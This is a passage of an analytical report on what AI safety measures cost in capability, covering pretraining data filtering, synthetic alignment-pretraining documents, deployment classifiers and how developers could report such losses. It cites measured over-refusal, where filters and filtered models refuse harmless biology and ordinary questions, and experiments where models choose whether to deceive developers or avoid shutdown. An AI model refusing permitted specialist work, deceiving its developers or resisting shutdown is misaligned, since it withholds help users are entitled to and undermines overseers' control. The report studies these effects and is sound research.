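O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They repeated some of the text left after filtering to keep the amount of training equal. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects closely related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the items that three other models could all answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

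| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | MMLU | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 | 56.05 |
| **Keyword list only** | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 55.53 |
| **Keyword list, with the classifier added in the last stage** | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 57.88 |
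| **Keyword list and classifier throughout** | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 | 57.37 |

When the model rated each answer separately, filtering lowered its score to near chance. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed 42–50% of the model's advantage over guessing. It also made the knowledge hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects.

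The apparent gains in general ability from two of the filters are probably due to chance. Most of the gain comes from one test, LAMBADA. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.87 on that test, almost 5 points higher than in the table. Using the scores reported there, the largest average gain falls from 1.8 points to 0.5.

The keyword list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a loss of that size, although differences between training runs might. Some loss is expected because MMLU includes biology, but the four subjects closest to the filter's target make up only about 5% of the questions. Even if accuracy on them had fallen from 50% to the level of guessing, the total would have dropped by only 1.3 points. The filter may therefore have also lowered scores in other subjects, such as medicine.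 O'Brien and colleagues report no loss in unrelated abilities, which fits the filters that include the classifier better than the keyword list alone.

Using both filtering steps throughout added 0.83% to the training compute. About two thirds of that went into running Llama models to prepare the filter, mostly to write training examples for the classifier. A developer wouldn't have to repeat this work for a larger model, so filtering should add an even smaller percentage for frontier models.

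Anthropic's filter had a weaker effect. It lowered a "medium" model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or harmless science, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

### Whether useful biology disappears too

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed useful biology from the training data. Even the classifier rejected papers on the causes of Crohn's disease, hepatitis B patients and lung transplant rejection. It also rejected an article about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a canceled basketball tournament. Losing a few such documents may not harm a model, because it can learn the same facts elsewhere, but a filter that removes most papers on a disease probably will.

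The tests were poorly suited to finding such harm. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's high school and college biology questions, of which there are about 450. With so few questions, the difference between two models scoring around 50% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points if their scores are treated as independent. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. This is sensible for separating harmless knowledge from hazardous knowledge, but these are the fields where legitimate users would be most likely to notice a loss.

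Part of the fall in the WMDP-Bio score reflects a loss of useful knowledge. The test's questions are meant to be harmless, and some concern ordinary research. One is about which viral vectors deliver genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapy researchers would need to know. No experiment here tested filtered models on the work that virologists or vaccine developers do.

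Other experiments also found that damage appears first in neighboring fields. When Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology. The filtered models were slightly worse at biology and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

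Some subjects may be impossible to separate from each other. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, and lists unexpected effects of filtering on other domains as an open question. Developers don't always train the unfiltered comparison model needed to answer it. The biological model Evo 2 was trained without certain viral genomes, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well it would have performed with them.

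Developers can give specialists access to some of the knowledge that filtering removes from a model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database that only trusted users can access. But the same ability weakens the safeguard against anyone else who already has the relevant documents.

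### Filtering in larger models

None of the 2026 experiments filtered dangerous knowledge from a language model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but two of them trained models of several sizes to see how filtering's effect changes with size. Rathi and Radford used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best filter hid individual medical words and phrases, so the model could still learn from the rest of the document. With this filter, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute.

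The filtering method also affected over-refusal. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Refusals of ordinary questions didn't noticeably increase when individual words were hidden instead.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Data filtering removed more of the targeted knowledge from larger models, while the drop in performance on other text stayed small. At 800 million parameters, the filtered models predicted general text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% less compute.

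That figure probably understates how much a real filter would reduce a model's useful capabilities. Roland and colleagues assembled the virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics texts separately, so they knew exactly what to remove and removed nothing useful by mistake. When they labeled only half of the data, the filtered models learned those subjects about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the compute.

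Researchers also tested a way to avoid choosing between a safe model and a useful one. For each dangerous subject, they added a small group of parameters, or module, to each layer and trained the model to store knowledge of that subject there. The developer can then, for example, switch the virology module off for the public and on for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions and uses the same compute as training one ordinary model. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in one part of each layer.

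Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company hasn't applied the module method to any Claude model and may never do so. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would preserve the separation.

Frontier models could also respond differently to filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Some frontier developers already filter their data and could check whether this happens. OpenAI said it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how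 much, or how well the filter worked.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but it can learn a habit such as deception from many kinds of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) therefore tried adding text as well as removing it.

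Tice and colleagues generated millions of synthetic documents, written as research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction. In each one, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and the document explains its choice. Documents in which the AI chose well made up about 1% of the training data for one model with 6.9 billion parameters. To measure the model's behavior, the researchers described a scenario and asked it to choose between two actions.

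| Training data | Bad choices in scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary data** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most text about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Stories of bad choices added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Stories of good choices added** | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the removal also discarded 9% of the pretraining data. The effect persisted after post-training. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples picked the wrong option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. But these are answers to a questionnaire, and a model that picks the right option may still act differently during a long task.

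Tice and colleagues report that average performance on seven general tests fell by at most 4 percentage points, which they call a minimal safety tax. That description is generous, because if tenfold compute adds 10 points to a score, losing 4 points is equivalent to training with 60% less compute. The added computation is small, however. A model with 32 billion parameters would use about 1.5% as much compute as the training run to write all the extra text, not counting any reasoning before it wrote.

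Tice and colleagues argue for their method partly because it places little burden on developers, and competing developers are more likely to adopt such methods. They stress that it needs no new architecture, training algorithm or filter. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gives most of the benefit, so a company can try the method on an existing model. The argument is sound, but whether the burden is small enough depends on how close the real loss in capability is to 4 points.

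### Filters on inputs and outputs

A deployment filter is usually a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. The filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so its knowledge is unchanged, and users whose requests never trigger the filter get the same answers as before. Anthropic points out that an attacker who gets past these defenses can still reach the dangerous knowledge. The filter can also stop legitimate users, who then can't get the knowledge they need even though the model has it.

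Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from early 2025, are the best-documented example. The company wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had language models generate training examples from it. One classifier trained on these examples checks inputs, and another scores the output as the model writes it, which lets it stop an answer partway through.

An early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute. The improved version increased refusals in a sample of ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Unlike filtering training data, running the classifiers takes extra compute on every request. If a company uses as much compute to run a model as it did to train it, the classifiers would use almost a quarter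 as much compute as the training run.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that uses much less compute. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity to screen every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The large reduction in compute suggests that most of the 2025 version's overhead came from its design and wasn't necessary for safety.

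A filter that rarely refuses harmless requests overall can still refuse many from specialists. Suppose that one request in 200 concerns infectious disease and that all the mistaken refusals fall on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filter refuses 10% of harmless questions about infectious disease. Similarly, the filters on Claude Fable 5 stopped science questions far more often than ordinary sessions.

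Researchers have few good tests for over-refusal. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for biology, cites a dataset of over-refusals in biology that was still awaiting human review. A useful test would consist of real requests from specialists.

### Costs by type of intervention

The table compares the main drawbacks measured so far. The figures come from different models and tests, so they show roughly where each intervention has large drawbacks but can't be used to rank the interventions precisely. "No measurement" means none of the experiments described here measured that drawback.

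| Intervention | Accuracy on general tests | Over-refusal | Computation | Loss of legitimate specialist use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety training** | From a gain of 4 points to a loss of 43 on single mathematics tests | 0.7–6.5% of harmless requests in one experiment | Usually small compared with pretraining | No measurement on professional tasks |
| **Filtering pretraining data** | From a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.8 on average in *Deep Ignorance* | Large increase after removing whole medical documents; none noticeable after hiding single words | Less than 1% of training compute | Slight loss in neighboring biology; no measurement on professional tasks |
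| **Removable modules** | Little loss in predicting general text; no measurement on tasks | No measurement | Same training compute; slightly more to run the model | Avoidable for approved users; no measurement on professional tasks |
| **Adding text about well-behaved AI** | Loss of at most 4 points on average | No measurement | About 1% more training text, plus the compute to write it | No measurement |
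| **Constitutional classifiers, 2025** | Model unchanged; loss only where the filter intervenes | 0.38 points more refusals in ordinary traffic | 23.7% more to run the model | No measurement |
| **Constitutional classifiers, 2026** | Model unchanged; loss only where the filter intervenes | 0.05% of ordinary traffic | About 1% more to run the model | No measurement |
| **Filters on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1** | 37.6 points lower on GPQA Diamond when refusals count as failures, compared with using a fallback model | Fable 5 switched to its fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of them perhaps rightly | No measurement | Fable 5.1 refused 17–49% of one set of biology tasks, depending on the software |

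## How the capability cost of safety could be reported

Anthropic comes closest to publishing how much safety measures reduce a model's capabilities, because it releases one model in two forms. Its September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters but looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted customers. Anthropic could measure the effect of its safeguards by running every test on both forms, but only one of the 14 lines in its summary of capability results gives them separate scores.

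### What Anthropic tested on each version

Anthropic also had a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training. Mythos 5.1 is not helpful-only, although Anthropic describes it in one passage as having no safeguards. With the filters off and no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it still gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. Comparing Fable with Mythos therefore measures how much the filters reduce capability, and comparing Mythos with the helpful-only version would give a rough estimate of the reduction from safety training.

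| Tests | Helpful-only version | Mythos 5.1, filters off | Fable 5.1, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert trials on biological and chemical weapons** | Most trials | – | – |
| **Automated tests on known biological weapons** | Several scores | Other scores | – |
| **Offensive cybersecurity** | – | Yes | – |
| **Life sciences research** | – | Yes | – |
| **Terminal-Bench 4.0** | – | 60.9% | 55.8% |
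| **Office, legal and health tasks** | – | – | Yes |

Anthropic ran no general tests on the helpful-only version, so readers can't calculate how much safety training reduces the model's capabilities. The version would also be a flawed comparison because it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that the version's scientific judgment may be worse than the released model's.

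The life sciences row is the most frustrating because biologists are among the users most likely to trigger a filter, but Anthropic gives only the scores that Mythos 5.1 achieved without one, such as 61.9% on a test of single-cell data analysis. For offensive cybersecurity, the loss of capability is intentional. Anthropic explains that the filters trigger so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over.

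### The five points on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 long tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened, in a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). This post on a developer's blog argues that the whole loss fell on work the filters were never meant to affect. That is plausible given the subjects, but Anthropic would have to list the interrupted tasks to settle it. The word "earlier" suggests that customers now lose less than 5.1 points.

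paddo considers the gap real because the standard error is only about two points per model. The standard error of the difference is larger, though, and gives a 95% margin of about 5 points if the two scores are independent. Anthropic's standard errors also match what one gets by treating every attempt as independent, although it made 10 or 15 attempts at each task. The gap is equivalent to between three and four tasks out of 66, so another set of tasks could easily show a much larger or smaller loss.

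Anthropic reports that in Fable 5.1's 324 attempts at Toolathlon, a test of using office and web tools, the filters passed some or all of the work to Opus 4.8 in 11 attempts and ended four more, which counted as failures. Those four lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, below three older Claude models, but Anthropic had tested those models with their filters off. It gives no Toolathlon score for Mythos 5.1, which would have been the right comparison.

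The share of interrupted work also depends on whether a developer counts runs or turns. When Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild computer programs from scratch, a fallback model took at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but less than 1% of all turns. A company could accurately report whichever figure suited it.

The fallback can change a product's safety as well as its ability. In one attack test that paddo describes, none of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself led to a successful attack, and every success came through a fallback model, so a buyer needs results for the complete product. The test doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted the successful attacks, because the filters had sent the most suspicious requests to a fallback model.

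### Over-refusal in current system cards

Anthropic measured over-refusal with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the one used on Anthropic's website. The same prompt cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 5.3% to 0.5%. This is a good example of how to report a safeguard, because it gives the reduction in harmful responses and the increase in over-refusal for the same model. But Anthropic ran these tests without its production filters, so the results don't show how often those filters would block a biologist's harmless questions.

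According to paddo, Anthropic announced that its biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless questions than before. Customers can't work out from this relative improvement how often they will get a refusal, because an 85% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 3% or from 1% to 0.15%.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini included an over-refusal score, and OpenAI tested helpful-only versions for dangerous capabilities. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave the change in unjustified refusals since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing two generations can't isolate the effect of a safeguard, because almost everything else about the model changed too. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training comes closer to measuring a capability cost, but it doesn't separate safety training from the rest of post-training, and it dates from 2023.

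Anthropic could easily improve its reporting with its next release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November models are again one model with different safeguards, and that more organizations can now apply for Mythos. An approved organization could test both itself. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the description of how Anthropic trained the model.

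### Reasons to shade the number

A developer that wants to reassure customers can make the capability loss from safety measures look small without lying. It can use saturated tests, ask too few questions to detect a loss, or measure over-refusal with the filters off. A developer that wants to resist regulation can make the loss look large by testing a crude early filter and counting every refusal as a failure. Results from the same product can support either claim. Fable 5 scored 93% or 56% on the same science questions, depending on whether the fallback's answers counted.

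Anthropic has a further reason to publish a gap between Fable and Mythos, since the gap advertises how good the restricted model is. Most companies have no restricted model to promote. The first company to publish a full account would also look worse than competitors that published nothing, even if its safeguards reduced capability less than theirs did. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the areas where companies are most secretive, and the same seems likely for disclosure of how safeguards affect capability. A common format that every large developer had to use would remove the disadvantage of publishing first.

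### Safetywashing

A company can also claim that a safety improvement was free when the model simply became more capable. Ren and colleagues described this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common capability tests and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models:

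capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Each *z* is a model's standardized score on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. Ren and colleagues then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety test.

Scores on many safety tests followed general capability. TruthfulQA, which many people treated as a test of honesty, followed it closely, so a developer could get a higher score just by training a larger model. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) followed capability much less. On WMDP, where knowing less counts as safer, more capable models did worse.

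Even the choice of formula affected whether scores improved with capability. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on the Brier score, a common measure of the error in a model's stated probabilities, because it also rewards accuracy. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy did not show this pattern.

A company can report a capability gain as a safety gain. Suppose a new training stage raises a model's scores on both TruthfulQA and mathematics, so the safety measure seems to have improved capability. If the same amount of ordinary training would have raised both scores, the improvement is not evidence of a safety gain. The company can test for this by training a copy of the earlier model on ordinary data for just as long and checking whether both scores rise.

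The correlations describe differences between models, so they may not hold when a safety intervention changes a single model. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, for example, preference training raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score but lowered its mathematics score. A high correlation is a reason to demand a proper comparison model, but it doesn't show that a particular gain is fake. A gain in honesty that comes from greater capability still helps users, though it isn't evidence that the company's safety work produced it.

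In a later review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that safety scores can improve while it remains uncertain whether a model has the property they are meant to measure. They recommend reporting capability, behavior under attack and disclosure separately instead of combining them into one safety score. In their review, they recorded each defense's robustness alongside the reported loss of usefulness. A developer's report should do the same, since a safeguard that barely reduces capability has little value if it doesn't work.

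### What would be dangerous to publish

Some results from testing a model with and without safety measures are sensitive, especially a helpful-only model's scores on dangerous tasks. Anthropic already publishes some results of this kind, such as Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. An attacker could use such a score to choose which model to target, although the score itself contains no virology knowledge.

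Anthropic used a less revealing form of disclosure for Claude Opus 5, at least in its summary, where it reported that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own and that the fully trained model refused. Readers learn what the safeguard does without getting a detailed profile of what the model can do without it.

Details of the intervention can also help attackers and rivals, but disclosing broad categories is less risky. For example, Anthropic discloses that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Customers need to know this, and attackers would soon discover it anyway.

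Developers can avoid most of these dangers by publishing only the score differences on general tests. Reporting that a safeguard lowers a mathematics score by half a point doesn't reveal how much the unguarded model knows about pathogens. Developers usually publish the released model's score already, so the only new information is the comparison model's score on harmless questions.

General tests leave out the work of users who lose the most capability to safety measures, including biologists and security engineers. Tests of legitimate specialist work would cover much of what is missing at little extra risk. In the life sciences, Anthropic has already published the unguarded model's scores, which are the more sensitive half of the comparison. Adding Fable's scores would mainly show how often its filters interfere with the work.

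### A short report

The report below is a proposal that combines the methods and access arrangements discussed so far. No law or industry standard requires such a report. **All the numbers are invented** and describe a fictional model trained to refuse help with biological weapons.

| Field | The public | Regulator, in confidence | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intervention** | Last stage of safety training, with its purpose and date | Amount and sources of the training data | Training examples and scoring rules |
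| **Comparison model** | Twin from the same checkpoint, trained on ordinary instructions instead | Any other differences between the two | Access to both models |
| **Tests** | Names, versions and settings, fixed in advance | Every test the developer ran, published or not | Questions and both models' answers |
| **Loss on general tests** | 0.6 ± 0.5 points (12,000 questions) | 0.4 and 0.8 points in two repeat pairs of training runs | Result for each question |
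| **Loss on legitimate biology** | 4.1 ± 1.2 points (3,000 questions) | Results by field | Result for each question |
| **Loss on long tasks** | 2.0 ± 3.9 points (500 tasks); inconclusive | Results by type of task | Complete records of both models' work |
| **Refusal share** | 0.2% of general questions; 4.5% of biology questions, of which the twin gets 70% right | Rates among actual customers | The refused requests |
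| **Added computation** | 0.4% of training compute; answers 3% longer | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Training logs |
| **Benefit** | Harmful answers fall from 40% to 2% | Results by type of attack | Successful attacks and helpful-only results |
| **Who checked it** | Assessor's name, what it checked and what access the developer refused | Assessor's full report | – |

The losses are paired differences, with 95% margins of error that reflect the choice of questions. This training hardly affects general ability but makes the model somewhat less useful to biologists. Refusals account for about 3.2 of the 4.1 points lost in biology (4.5% × 70), so the developer should try to reduce refusals first. The result for long tasks is too imprecise to support any claim, and the form requires the developer to say so.

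The regulator's column discourages selective reporting, because a company that ran 30 tests and published the best ten would have to show an official the other 20. Assessors need access to both the safeguarded model and the comparison model, since a developer could otherwise pick a weak comparison model and make its safeguard appear not to reduce capability. Ideally, assessors would also choose some of the test questions after training ends. Embedded assessors could do this work, but they would need a wider remit than any announced so far.

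Developers should complete one form for each major safety intervention and another for all of them together, because the combined reduction in capabilities may not equal the sum of the individual reductions. For example, if safety training already makes a model refuse a question, a filter that blocks the same question does not reduce its capabilities further.

The form would take the most work to complete when the safety measure is filtering or adding pretraining data. In that case, a developer could train a pair of smaller models instead. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, less than 1% of the chip-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The developer would have to label the result as an estimate from a small model.

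The form also needs a new date and new numbers whenever the safeguard changes. By the time Anthropic published its Terminal-Bench score, it had apparently improved the filters that caused the gap.
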